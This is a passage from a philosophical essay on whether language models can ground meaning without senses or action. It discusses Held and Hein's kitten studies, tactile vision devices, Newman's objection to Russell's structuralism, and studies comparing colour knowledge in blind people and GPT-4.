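In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published an experiment on kittens raised in the dark. Pairs of kittens spent three hours a day in a lighted carousel. One kitten in each pair could walk around, and a mechanical linkage moved the other along with it, so both received much the same visual stimulation. The second kitten could move its legs, but this did not affect where it went.

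Held and Hein then placed the kittens on a "visual cliff", where a sheet of glass covers a shallow step on one side and what looks like a steep drop on the other. Only the walkers distinguished the two sides. Held and Hein concluded that animals must move themselves to develop visual skills.

In 1970, Hein, Held and a colleague let kittens use one eye while walking and the other while riding. The same kitten later passed the cliff test with its walking eye and failed it with its riding eye, so the riders can't have failed because they had become reluctant to respond to anything they saw.

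Inattention could still explain the result, because a bored kitten might learn little through whichever eye was open during the rides. Other researchers also had trouble reproducing the original result. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues gave some riders toy cars to watch and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads against a switch. Both groups learned to tell the shallow side from the deep side without walking, but kittens that had the same amount of light and nothing to hold their attention did not learn to do so.

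This is a serious problem for the claim that kittens have to walk to see depth. It is less of a problem for the claim that they have to act, because it is very hard to make an awake animal completely passive, and the kittens watching the cars moved their heads freely and often, changing their view each time.

In 1958 Held and Hein had people look at their own hand through a prism that shifted everything sideways. Some moved the hand themselves, some had an experimenter move it for them, and some kept it still. Only those who moved it themselves learned to correct for the shift. In 1961 Held and another colleague found that people wearing prisms adapted if they walked around, but not if someone pushed them in a wheelchair.

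Later researchers got different results. Briscoe cites experiments from the 1960s and 1970s in which people adapted even though somebody else moved their hand, and others in which they adapted without moving at all. Adaptation depended on whether people could easily notice that the hand looked to be in one place and felt to be in another. Moving the hand themselves helps because people feel its position more precisely when they are moving it than when it is at rest. This explains both sets of results fairly well, and it means that self-movement is a good source of information about the mismatch but isn't required for adaptation.

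### Seeing with the skin

A device from the late 1960s let researchers study adults learning to perceive through an unfamiliar channel. White, Saunders and colleagues (1970), in *Seeing with the skin*, connected a television camera to 400 small vibrators in the back of a dental chair. The vibrators formed a 20 by 20 grid about 10 inches square, and each one buzzed when its part of the camera's picture was bright. The team, which included the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita, tested 25 people blind from birth, five who had lost their sight later in childhood, and more than 50 sighted people, who wore blindfolds when they used the vibrators.

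Control of the camera made a large difference to learning. When users had to identify a circle, a square or a triangle with the camera fixed and no feedback, they were still close to guessing after 60 trials. With the camera fixed but experimenters correcting their mistakes, users reached 60% after 54 trials and took about 6 seconds to answer. When they were corrected and could also pan the camera across the shapes, they got everything right by the third block of 18 trials, usually within a second. Correction clearly helped on its own, but the rise from 60% to 100% was probably due to camera movement alone.

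Other tasks hardly required movement. Six experienced blind users judged whether stripes were vertical or horizontal, and six sighted people made the same judgments from a screen showing the state of the vibrators. Together, the two groups made one mistake in 480 trials, and neither moved the camera much. When the task was to say which edge of a checkerboard sloped away from the camera, the blind users always scanned it. They were right 83% of the time and took 8.4 seconds, while the sighted group was right 97% of the time and took 2.8 seconds. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time. Much of the blind users' delay probably came from having to turn two wheels on the tripod to aim the camera.

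Users talked about feelings on their backs when the camera was fixed, but about objects in front of them when they moved it. Psychologists call this change distal attribution. White and colleagues thought it plausible that a match between the user's movements and the changes in the signal was both necessary and sufficient for it.

Some of their own observations don't fit well with the claim that control of the camera is necessary. Users sometimes ducked when a sudden turn of the zoom lever enlarged the image on their backs. Presumably they weren't turning the lever themselves, since the change startled them. When two rods on a turntable rotated in front of the camera, some sighted people described movement in depth the first time they felt it. In both cases the signal changed while the camera stayed still. But these people may have practised with the camera beforehand, so control could still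 have been necessary at an earlier stage.

Later accounts disagree about how much people can perceive with a fixed camera. According to *From Sensory Substitution to Perceptual Supplementation*, users of a fixed camera felt little more than patterns on the skin, while those who could hold it learned in about 15 hours to recognise complex forms, even faces, and to locate them in space. The review *The future of sensory substitution, addition, and expansion via haptic devices* (2023) reports that people learned over several days to identify objects that passed in front of a camera on a tripod, and did better when they pointed the camera themselves. The original results lie somewhere between the two. It is also doubtful that action is sufficient for distal attribution, at least in the short term. *The Unfolding Space Glove* (2022) tested a device that turned the layout of the wearer's surroundings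 into vibrations on the hand. After two hours, participants' comments showed that they closely connected the vibrations with their movements and with places around them, but gave no clear sign of distal attribution.

Briscoe explains the effect of controlling the camera without appealing to mastery of sensorimotor contingencies. Buzzing on the back is normally caused by something touching the back, and the perceptual system of a user who sits still gets no evidence against that assumption. But if the buzzing changes when the user turns a camera on a tripod, its cause is probably something in front of the camera, because ordinary touch wouldn't change that way.

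The user also has to know which way the camera is facing. A buzz in the middle of the grid comes from something straight ahead if the camera faces forwards, but from something 30 degrees to the right if the camera is turned that far. Users who turn the camera themselves can feel its direction in their arms. Briscoe argues that other sources could in principle provide the same information just as well.

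Results from an even simpler device support this interpretation. Siegle and Warren (2007) studied 31 sighted people who used a stripped-down system. In experiments they published in 2010, the system consisted of one light sensor on a fingertip and one motor on the back. The motor ran only while the finger pointed at a lamp. People learned to judge the lamp's distance by sweeping an arm back and forth.

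A single on-off signal doesn't give the distance to the lamp, but the distance can be calculated from the signal and two arm positions. Suppose the motor runs when the finger points straight ahead, and runs again when the hand has moved 40 cm sideways and turned 21.8 degrees back towards the lamp. The lamp is then 40 / tan 21.8°, or about 100 cm, away. The eyes use disparity for the same kind of triangulation. The calculation needs the 40 cm and the 21.8 degrees, but the result is the same whoever moved the arm.

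### People who have never made the movement

According to motor simulation theories, which tie perception even more closely to the body, people recognise what someone else is doing by covertly preparing to make the same movement. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* proposes testing this with people born without the relevant limbs. If such simulation is crucial, they should do worse on tasks that depend on it.

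*Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2023) revisits a study the same researchers published in 2016. Five people born without upper limbs watched videos of an actress miming familiar actions, such as playing the guitar or cutting with scissors, while the researchers measured how much of each video they needed to see. All five did as well as the controls. They then watched animations that showed a moving body only as a few dots at the main joints. Compared with the controls, three of the five had more trouble with arm actions than with leg actions, but the other two were slightly better at the arm actions. In 2016 Vannuscorps and Caramazza took those two as proof that vision can be enough without motor simulation, even under extreme conditions.

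They have since changed their minds about part of this. They added three participants, making eight, and compared them with 27 controls. The eight again recognised the mimed actions normally, but with the dots they were significantly less accurate on arm actions than on leg actions. The researchers also found that about 30% of ordinary people would show an even larger advantage for arm actions than the two exceptions did. They now think that vision alone handles clear and familiar actions, and that silent imitation helps with difficult ones, perhaps by keeping an unfamiliar posture in memory for a few extra seconds.

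Four of the eight people described as "born without upper limbs" had at least some fingers, and one of these had normally working hands just below the shoulders, so the test isn't quite as clean as that description suggests. But other cases support the same conclusion. *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task* describes a man with no experience of upper limb movement, not even a phantom limb, who had to say whether drawings showed left or right hands. He was as fast and accurate as the controls, and like them he was slower when the hand was in a position that would be awkward to adopt. Researchers had taken this slowing as a sign that people solve the task by imagining moving their own hands.

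People whose faces have been paralysed from birth provide similar evidence. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* reports that some of them recognise expressions efficiently although they have never been able to make them. The paper describes this as an existence proof and allows that these people may have developed unusually good visual systems to compensate. But if vision can compensate, simulation isn't necessary for recognising expressions.

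So understanding an action doesn't require being able to perform it. But these studies don't show that a perceiver could learn without acting at all, since everyone in them could move their eyes and head, and nearly all could walk. No human case is likely to settle that question. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, knows of nobody who has lacked every sense from birth, including the bodily ones, and thinks such a person would very probably never develop the ability to think. He adds that this is a point about human biology and may not apply to other kinds of thinker.

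### Other people's experiments

Many texts describe interventions and their results, including recipes, repair manuals, laboratory notebooks and complaints about operating mistakes. The TextWorld transcripts and the training examples in Jin and Rinard's grid world also record actions. A network that learns from such records isn't limited to the equivalent of passive observation.

A reader is limited to the experiments that other people chose to do and write down. If nobody ever forced the hall light on, the reader can't find out whether the second or the third arrangement is correct. Text can also be vague about which events were interventions. "The porch light was on, and so was the hall light" leaves it unclear whether somebody had just tested the switch. A perceiver who has a question can do the experiment that answers it, which is an advantage over any fixed collection of text or film.

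A system can apparently learn to choose good experiments by watching. In *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models* (2023), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained an agent to imitate an expert that first experimented on a set of variables and then used what it had found to reach a goal. The agent chose none of the experiments in its training data. When the researchers later let it act, it discovered and used causal links that had never appeared in that data. They also found that a language model trained only to predict words could apply strategies of this kind after reading a few worked examples with explanations.

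The riding kittens seemed to show that a passive observer can't learn to control its own actions. Lampinen and colleagues' agent did learn something of the kind from passive training, but its records included the expert's actions and their results, whereas a riding kitten has no access to the walking kitten's decisions. Passive training taught the agent how to experiment, but it still had to run its own experiments to find out anything new.

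### Models that act

Language models now routinely get that chance. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it had trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to use tools through reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever led to a good result. A model with tools can write a program, run it, read the error message and try a correction. All four equations of the loop then apply. The program's output is the model's next input, and it depends on what the model wrote. During reinforcement learning, these consequences also change the model's weights.

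A system confined to text can still act. A language model can debug code, for example, while receiving only text. Even an ordinary chatbot affects what it reads next, because its questions influence the user's replies. The lack of action comes from learning by predicting a fixed collection of text, not from text itself.

An objector may reply that a computer file is very different from a coconut, and insist on a body. Some language models now have something like one. In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics, a version of its Gemini 2.0 model that takes camera images and spoken or written instructions and directly controls robot arms. But much of what it learned about movement came from recordings of people operating the robots by remote control. In training it was more like Lampinen's agent than the walking kitten, and its actions began to affect what it saw only when it was put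 to work.

Acting isn't enough for meaning either. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968. When a user told it to pick up a big red block, it would find the block in a small virtual world, check whether the move was possible and make it. Its next decision depended on the new arrangement, so it was part of a loop. But Winograd had fixed by hand what "block", "red" and "move" corresponded to. If SHRDLU's symbols were about blocks only because he decided they were, a real arm and real blocks wouldn't obviously change that.

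Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding, their term for a state being about something in the world. They distinguish this from sensorimotor grounding, which is a connection to perception and movement. The disagreement is over whether referential grounding depends on sensorimotor grounding, which everyone agrees text-only models lack.

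### Helping to learn and being part of meaning

Almost all the experiments above test whether action speeds up learning, or whether a perceiver can learn without it. Such experiments can't show that action is part of what meaning is, because something can help to produce a thing without being part of it, as an oven helps to make bread. Even if every kitten had to walk before it could see depth, it wouldn't follow that a kitten's perception of a drop consists partly in walking.

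The objector needs the claim about meaning. If action only helps with learning, a text-only model may learn more slowly and know less about causes, but a state it did acquire could still be about a beaker.

Chalmers distinguishes a weak version of the claim, that some thinking consists partly of processes involving motor action, from a strong version, that all thinking does. He finds the weak version much more plausible and doubts, for example, that arithmetic requires a body. Knowing how to ride a bicycle may well consist partly in being able to ride one. But only the strong version, or something close to it, would rule out meaning in every system that merely reads.

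Enactivists, who hold that perception is a form of skilled activity, have an argument for something like the strong version. They say that activity sets the standard of success, so without it no state could be right or wrong. A person who reaches for a cup and misses, for example, has failed at what they were trying to do. In Williams's example, nothing goes wrong for a network trained only to predict text if it keeps treating Warsaw as the capital after Poland moves its government elsewhere, whereas a courier with a letter for the prime minister would soon discover the mistake.

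This is a better argument than the appeal to kittens, because it explains why action might matter to meaning and not only to learning. But the world's response is what corrects the courier, and a system can be corrected by the world without acting on it. A forecaster can't change tomorrow's weather but still finds out tomorrow whether the forecast was right. The same is true of a network that predicts the next line of a weather station's records. The argument therefore supports a need for correction by the facts, which action often provides, and more reliably than ordinary text does.

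Enactivists could reply that forecasting is itself an activity, and that shifting attention counts as action even in someone who can't move. That seems reasonable, and it would explain why people who lose all movement still perceive. But readers also direct their attention, reread sentences and decide what to look up, so if shifting attention is enough, the need for action no longer separates perceivers from readers.

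One participant in the dental chair experiments was a psychologist who had been blind from birth. For several years he had taught introductory classes that an object's image grows as the object comes closer. One day in the chair, as someone brought an object towards the camera, he felt the image spread across his back and suddenly understood the relationship as something he could perceive. White and colleagues call this an "aha" experience. The device gave him something that his reading had not. But his earlier lectures had been correct, and they had been about size and distance, not about sentences in textbooks. Harnad would point out that the psychologist had spent his life walking towards things and picking them up.

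## Can structure alone give meaning, without senses?

Harnad and most of his critics agree that a system's states need some connection to the world to mean anything, but disagree about which connections are good enough. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists think both sides put too much weight on input. They argue that meaning depends largely on how a system's internal states relate to one another, so a system could have a good deal of meaning whether it received light, text or no input at all.

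### Thinking without sensing

The philosopher David Chalmers argues against what he calls the sense-thought thesis, that anything that thinks must be able to sense or must once have been able to. The thesis covers every possible thinker, not just humans. Even Aquinas, who held that nothing gets into the intellect without first being in the senses, would have rejected it, because he believed angels think without senses.

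Chalmers defines senses broadly to make the thesis that thinking requires them as easy to defend as he can. He counts anything that takes in signals from the environment, produces sensory experience or uses picture-like representations, and he includes bodily senses. To refute the thesis, he needs a possible "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had any sense, or even mental imagery. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna came close with his floating man, who comes into existence fully grown in mid-air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that they don't touch. Avicenna held that this man would still affirm his own existence. But the floating man could see if someone uncovered his eyes, so Chalmers instead imagines an AI system with no inputs or outputs that judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers.

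A system that thinks without senses seems conceivable, and Chalmers holds that whatever seems conceivable is possible unless something undermines the inference. The most serious challenge would be that thinking has a hidden essence. Chemists discovered that water is H2O, and researchers might likewise discover that all real thinking involves some state that requires senses. The isolated AI would then only be "schminking", which resembles thinking but lacks its essence. Chalmers sees no good candidate for such an essence, and he thinks a system that schminked would still be on a par with people who think.

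Several established views about the mind might seem to rule out a pure thinker, one that thinks without senses, but only their strong versions would do so. The strong version of each view covers all thoughts and the weak version only some, as with the claim that thinking involves motor action.

| View | Weak version | Strong version | Chalmers's answer to the strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept empiricism | Some concepts, such as red, consist partly of sensory representations | All concepts do, including two | The evidence on mathematical concepts favours non-sensory representations, and evidence about people doesn't settle what other thinkers need |
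| Externalism | Some thoughts, such as thoughts about water, depend partly on the thinker's environment | All thoughts do | The usual arguments don't cover a thinker who works out that two plus two is four without relying on anyone else |
| Extended mind | Some thinking consists partly of using tools in the environment | All thinking does | The standard argument assumes that some thinking happens without such tools |

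These answers are quick, as Chalmers admits, but they put the burden of proof on his opponents. The weaker part of the argument is the claim that we can conceive of a pure thinker. An opponent can say that we have conceived only of a sealed computer running through the steps of a proof, and that nothing makes the computer's states about numbers. Chalmers says he isn't offering a theory of what gives thoughts their content, so his argument doesn't answer this objection.

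He also accepts that a pure thinker would miss a lot. It couldn't fully grasp concepts such as red, painful or loud. At best it would be like Mary, the scientist in a thought experiment who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. It also couldn't fully grasp walking or dancing, and it would understand space only mathematically. It couldn't think of a nearby object as "that", and could think of Barack Obama only by description. But it could still have concepts of itself, number, logic, cause and law. It could suppose that something causes its thoughts, or that certain quantities obey certain laws.

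Chalmers describes a "pure thinker/talker", which can think and exchange sentences but has no other senses. Sentences about Obama could enable it to think about him, much as newspapers do for people, though it would still have only a partial grasp of red. Chalmers doesn't claim that any language model is a being of this kind, only that a lack of senses wouldn't stop a language model from thinking.

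Chalmers even doubts that there is a sharp line between text and sensory input for language models. An engineer can convert a photograph into a long string of characters and give it to a text-only model, which might process it much as an image model processes the original file. He is tentatively inclined to count this as a sort of sensing.

### Meaning as a role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object that Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that reference is the key to meaning. People understand "aphid-sized accordion" although there presumably aren't any. They also understand "postage stamp" without having considered everything that could be one. A country could make its stamps of clear glass, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. These stamps would have little in common except their role, which is roughly that someone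 pays for the stamp and attaches it to a letter to get the letter delivered. Because the concept has this role, people knew as soon as credit cards appeared that they could buy stamps with them.

Conceptual role theories explain a term's meaning by its relations to other terms. A standard example is f = m × a, or force equals mass times acceleration. The equation relates the three terms without quite defining any of them. Most people know very little about what mass ultimately is, yet the equation isn't meaningless to them.

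If this is right, researchers can't tell from a system's training data alone whether it has meanings, and have to look at how its internal states relate to one another. Piantadosi and Hill therefore reject the input objection's third premise, that a state which is merely a function of input shows no grasp of meaning. They think text can teach conceptual roles because people's use of concepts produced the text. Similarly, measurements of the Moon's path can support a theory of gravity because gravity shaped that path.

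They treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, which matters for some words and not for others. On this view, Bender and Koller's octopus lacks part of the role of "coconut", such as what coconuts look like, but may have other parts of it.

Piantadosi and Hill offer conceptual role as an alternative to explaining meaning through reference and truth. Chalmers also gives roles an important place, but he holds that a pure thinker's thoughts are true or false in the ordinary way, so "something causes my thoughts" is true if something does cause them. A concept's role helps explain how it gets this kind of content. For humans he adds another layer of content, which comes from experience and includes the look of colours, a view he develops in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*.

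The difference matters for world models because a state that tracks a beaker is interesting for its ability to be right or wrong about what the beaker holds, and a role alone doesn't obviously provide that. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* goes further, arguing that the words models produce need the right kind of intentions behind them to be meaningful, and that conceptual roles can't replace those intentions.

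A symbol's role can also fail to settle its meaning. Piantadosi and Hill say that a symbol means AND only if it interacts with TRUE and FALSE in the right way. Suppose a network has a symbol that combines two inputs, each 1 or 0, and gives 1 only when both are 1. If 1 means true and 0 means false, the symbol means AND. But if 1 means false and 0 means true, the symbol gives false only when both inputs are false, so it means OR. The relations among the symbols are the same on both readings, so something else has to decide between them, such as the fact that the system asserts the sentences it marks with 1. A larger network of concepts would rule out many alternative readings, but there is a general argument that structure alone can never rule out enough of them.

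### Russell, Newman and four notes

That argument was originally about perception. Demopoulos and Friedman write in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter* that Bertrand Russell's 1927 book marked his rejection of phenomenalism, the view that nothing exists beyond experiences. Russell instead adopted a causal theory of perception, in which our percepts are effects of events we don't perceive. He thought we could infer the structure of those events but not what they are like in themselves. For instance, if we hear notes of different pitches, we can infer that their causes also form a series in some respect, but not what that respect is.

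In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), Newman compared this to what someone could tell a blind man about a picture. Two collections have the same structure if we can pair off their members so that two members of one are related exactly when their partners in the other are. Newman's example is a group of people and a sheet of paper with a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two who know each other. The group and the drawing have the same structure, even though dots and lines are nothing like people and their acquaintance.

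Newman, a mathematician, pointed out that Russell's claim has almost no content. Russell claimed that some relation gives the unperceived events a certain structure, but he didn't say which relation. Whatever that structure is, any collection with the right number of members has some relation that gives it that structure.

If someone hears four notes and we link each note to its neighbours in pitch, the notes form a line. Russell would infer that the four causes of these notes also form a line under some relation. Any four things, such as a spoon, a bus ticket, the Moon and Napoleon, make six pairs. A two-way relation like acquaintance either holds or doesn't hold for each pair, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible relations among the four things.

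| Structure | How many of the 64 relations have it |
|---|---|
| All four in a line | 12 |
| One linked to each of the other three, with no other links | 4 |
| All four in a ring | 3 |
| Two separate pairs | 3 |

At least three relations have each structure in the table. So for any four things, some relation puts them in a line and another puts them in a ring. If we hear that some relation puts the causes of the notes in a line, we learn only that there are four causes. *Is Structure Not Enough* explains that, on Russell's view, the number of things is all we can discover by observation, because the rest follows from logic.

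Newman anticipated the reply that Russell meant a real relation, and that most of these 64 are only lists of pairs. He named four events a, α, β and γ, and considered the relation "has a name from a different alphabet". It holds between a and each of the other three but not among those three, which is the second structure in the table. The relation is silly, but it isn't only a list. To exclude it, Russell would have had to say that only important relations count, and Newman thought it absurd to make importance a basic feature of the world.

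### Eyes and text have the same problem

Newman was writing about the senses, and *A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* (2013) argues that a general form of his objection challenges every causal theory of perception. The objection also applies to a text-only model. If the model's vectors for colour words have the same structure as the colours, they also have the same structure as countless other collections of things. Williams imagines that the distances among states of a frog's brain happen to match the distances among asteroids in a distant galaxy, but nobody would conclude from this that the frog was thinking about asteroids.

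This doesn't make the probe results trivial. Newman said a claim about structure can be important if it concerns a definite relation we have specified. Researchers who use probes specify one, such as which beaker holds which liquid, and they could easily have failed to find a match in the network's states. But the researchers chose the relation, so the match doesn't by itself explain what makes those states about liquids rather than something else with the same structure.

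Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2023) discuss Newman's objection directly in *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements*. They compared the arrangement of words in language models with the arrangement of brain responses in people reading or hearing the same words. Given a brain response and a vocabulary of 1,291 words, their best mappings put the right word among the ten nearest up to about 25% of the time, compared with less than 1% by guessing. They point out that they specified the relation, nearness, and that it is the same for the models and the brains. This answers the charge of triviality, but a match between a model and a brain can't explain what either of them is about, because Newman's question applies to the brain as well.

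Newman's result is also easy to overstate. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013), a blog post, calls it a confusion to think that purely structural theories specify only how many things there are. Such theories can also make claims about what we observe, which observation can show to be false. Only what they add about unobserved things reduces to a claim about how many there are.

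Text is the closest thing a text-only model has to observation. A purely structural hypothesis about what lies behind the text would amount only to the claim that the text has certain patterns and that there are enough hidden things to produce them. This is very close to exhaustion, the claim that the model's states are about nothing beyond patterns in its input. But the same reasoning implies that a person's picture of the world is only about patterns in sensation and the number of hidden things behind them. Anyone who rejects that conclusion about people needs an answer to Newman's objection, and then has to ask whether the same answer could work for a text-only model.

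### Ways out of the objection

One option is to accept the view that Newman found absurd. The philosopher David Lewis later argued that some properties and relations are more natural than others, and that our words and thoughts tend to be about the natural ones. Vibrating faster is a natural relation, while having a name from a different alphabet isn't. Lewis's view helps a text-only model as much as a perceiver, because naturalness is a feature of the world, not of the input. But four weights can be ordered just as four vibrations can, and being heavier is also a natural relation, so naturalness alone doesn't explain why a person hearing the notes represents vibrations and not weights.

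Causes can explain that, because vibrations produced the notes and weights didn't. Putnam's brain in a vat has the same internal structure as an ordinary brain and differs only in what causes its states. Russell relied on a causal connection too. In a letter to Newman in April 1928, he conceded that his claim to know only structure was either false or trivial, and said he had always assumed that unperceived events were continuous in space and time with percepts. Landini argues in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* (2018) that the published letter is missing a "not", so its exact meaning is disputed.

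The causal link only has to exist, and the thinker doesn't have to describe it or even know about it. This answers the objection that causation is just one more relation that we know only by its structure. A text-only model has such links through the people who wrote its training text, so causation can help give its words meaning too, unless there is some other reason why the links can't pass through writers.

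The way a system uses a structure also limits what the structure could be about. Williams borrows the example of neurons that differ slightly in colour. The pattern of colours might match something in the world, but no process in the brain responds to it, so the colours don't represent anything. Some language models, however, respond to relations among their vectors. Williams describes an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who found a vector that a network added when going from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector while the network was processing "China" moved it towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so this is only part of how the network works, but relations like this one clearly affect what it does.

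Newman instead concluded that we must know at least one relation directly, the relation between two events that are next to each other in the causal order. If we know this relation, we learn something when we are told that it orders unperceived events in a line. But he warned that we presumably learn about this relation from our own percepts, and must then extend the idea to cover atoms. And once we allow direct knowledge of one relation, it is hard to say why we shouldn't have direct knowledge of others.

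This answer favours the senses more than the others do, because people have heard one note as higher than another and seen one thing next to another. It also poses some difficulty for Chalmers. A pure thinker's hypothesis that certain quantities obey certain laws avoids Newman's objection only if the thinker's concept of a law involves more than structure. Chalmers counts law and cause among the concepts that don't need senses, but he also traces such concepts largely to their psychological role. Perhaps a thinker could learn what causation is by noticing that one of its thoughts leads to another. That would be direct knowledge without senses, but nobody has shown that language models have anything like it.

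Direct knowledge of experience also gives people little knowledge of the world. Someone who knows exactly how lavender looks can't tell from this which mixtures of light produce that look. If causal links and use can explain what a state is about, direct knowledge of experience is needed mainly for concepts of how things look or feel. These are much the same concepts that Chalmers says a pure thinker couldn't fully grasp.

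### Where does the octopus learn "lavender"?

Julian Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, extends Bender and Koller's story to colour words. Suppose O has listened for so long that it knows where every colour word lies on three scales, from light to dark, from warm to cool and from saturated to washed out. It doesn't know what any of these six words stands for. One day it follows the cable to the surface and asks A to show it examples of each. It can then pick out lavender, although nobody has ever shown it anything lavender. (Real octopuses are probably colour-blind, but O is unusual in other ways too.)

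Michael notes that we can, in principle, measure how much information a learner gets from patterns alone and how much more it needs to attach them to the right things. Suppose O already knows that its scales match three visible differences between colours, but not which scale matches which difference, or which end is which. There are 3! = 6 ways to match them and 2³ = 8 ways to choose the ends, so there are 48 possibilities. Choosing among them takes log₂ 48, or about 5.6 bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If there are 100 colour words and each scale has 10 steps, each word could be in any of 1,000 places. Learning all their positions takes 100 × log₂ 1,000, or about 997 bits. On these made-up figures, A's demonstrations provide less than 1% of the information O needs.

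Newman's objection shows why this count understates the octopus's difficulty. The count assumes that O knows the scales have to do with colour, but the same structure could fit sounds that vary in pitch, loudness and length, so without that assumption there are far more than 48 possibilities. Text can help, since people mention lavender in connection with paint, flowers and eyes, but O then also has to work out what those words are about.

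Michael says O learned what "lavender" means "partly underwater, and partly on land." The comparison with other octopuses supports this. An octopus that saw the same six demonstrations but had never listened to the cable couldn't pick out lavender, and neither could one that had listened but never surfaced.

He also argues that if O had seen the demonstrations first and then heard where lavender lies on the scales, most people would say it had learned the word from what it heard. An ideal learner draws the same conclusions from the same evidence in either order, so what O heard underwater must have taught it just as much. This is convincing about how much information O gained underwater, but it doesn't show that O understood the word before it surfaced, because O may have needed both pieces of evidence, whichever came first.

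Suppose someone has a note saying that treasure lies 40 paces north of the old oak, but doesn't know which oak. They can't find the treasure, but the note is already about a particular place, because its writer buried the treasure there. If causal links through writers are enough for reference, O's state was similarly about lavender while it was still underwater, and the demonstrations gave it the ability to recognise the colour. If meaning requires that ability, as Harnad holds, O acquired the meaning on land, even though it already had nearly all the information. Chalmers would probably say that O had a partial grasp of the concept underwater, like Mary's in her room. Some of this disagreement is about what to call O's state before it surfaced. Chalmers (2023) similarly thinks, in *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, that whether language models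 really understand becomes a verbal question at some point.

Bender accepts that a small "toe hold" outside the text, combined with the patterns in it, could in principle let a system learn a great deal. Michael argues that text may itself contain such toeholds. Bender and Koller had claimed that a model trained only on code in the programming language Java couldn't learn what programs do when they run. But public code includes tests, with lines that specify the result a function should return for a given input. To predict how such a line ends, a model often has to work out what the function does.

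Text can contain a program's result but not the look of lavender. The closest it comes is to specify the colour in numbers. The standard list of colour names for web pages gives lavender as 230, 230, 250, the amounts of red, green and blue light on a scale from 0 to 255. A model that has learned these numbers from text can write a program that turns a screen lavender, without ever having received light.

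## What people and models learn about the sensory world from words

Text can carry at least some facts about colour, such as lavender's colour code, but it is less clear how many others it can carry. If text and the senses differ in kind, there should be some facts about the sensory world that no amount of text can teach. If they differ only in how much information they carry, learners should do worst on the subjects people write about least, and more or better text should narrow the gap.

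Researchers have tested language models and people born blind, who learn about colour largely from what others say. The studies measure whether a learner's answers match those of people with the relevant senses. A good score shows that the learner's input contained the information, or enough to work it out, but not whether the learner's states are about colours. Harnad could treat even a perfect score as skilled use of ungrounded words, while Piantadosi and Hill could treat the same score as evidence of meaning.

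### Colour without sight

In 2021 Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University compared 20 adults blind from birth with 19 sighted adults. The two groups gave very different answers when asked for the usual colours of everyday objects. Barratt reported for the British Psychological Society that all the sighted participants called bananas yellow, but only half of the blind participants did.

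The groups agreed much more closely when they rated, from 1 to 7, how likely two randomly chosen things of the same kind were to have the same colour. Both groups expected two lemons to match but not two cars. They also expected two stop signs to match, since the colour of a stop sign serves a function. A blind participant could therefore correctly expect lemons to share a colour while being wrong about which colour it is.

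With familiar objects, the blind group drew a somewhat weaker contrast between natural things and artefacts like cars. With invented objects, there was no reliable difference between the groups. We would expect roughly this pattern if sighted people were partly remembering what things like lemons look like, and both groups were otherwise reasoning from the same ideas about why things have colours. According to Medical Xpress' *Blind people can't see color, but understand it the same way* (2021), the researchers suspected that people pick up these ideas through conversation and reading, but didn't know at what age.

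So for these participants, language conveyed the general principles of colour better than particular facts. One reason may be that sighted people rarely mention that a banana is yellow. Some smaller language models even give a banana's colour as green, apparently because people name the colour more often when it is unusual. Larger models mostly avoid this mistake.

Bedny's group returned to the subject in 2025. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 people blind from birth and 59 sighted people to guess how many colours various artefacts have. The 60 artefacts came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and painkillers. In each pair, having many colours would help only one artefact serve its purpose. Blind and sighted participants both guessed that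 this artefact had more colours, by about the same margin. A blind participant explained that colours in a fairy tale book grab a child's attention, while a sighted participant said that the fairy tale books at home were colourful.

The researchers gave the same task to a version of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The table shows how well the guesses agreed. A correlation of 1 means the rankings were the same, and 0 means they were unrelated.

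| Comparison | All 60 artefacts (average over participants) | Differences within the 30 pairs (group averages) |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted people with other sighted people | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Blind people with sighted people | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Blind people with GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Sighted people with GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.23 (not significant) |

GPT-4 agreed better with the blind group than with the sighted group on the differences within pairs. There were only 30 pairs, so chance may explain some of this, but the result fits the idea that the model and the blind participants had both learned from language. Neither GPT-4 nor the blind group matched the sighted group as well as sighted people matched each other, so sight still seems to add something.

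GPT-4 began explaining its guess about instruction manuals with "Most I've seen", although it had never looked at one. A sighted person could truthfully give the same explanation. This is one reason why similar answers from a person and a model don't show what the answers mean to each of them.

### The other senses of blind people

Blind people have peeled bananas, eaten sweets and turned the pages of books, so they don't learn about the world from text alone. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025) asked 17 Dutch speakers who had lost their sight early in life and 17 matched sighted speakers to rate 100 nouns. The participants rated from 0 to 5 how strongly people experience each thing through six senses, including sensations inside the body.

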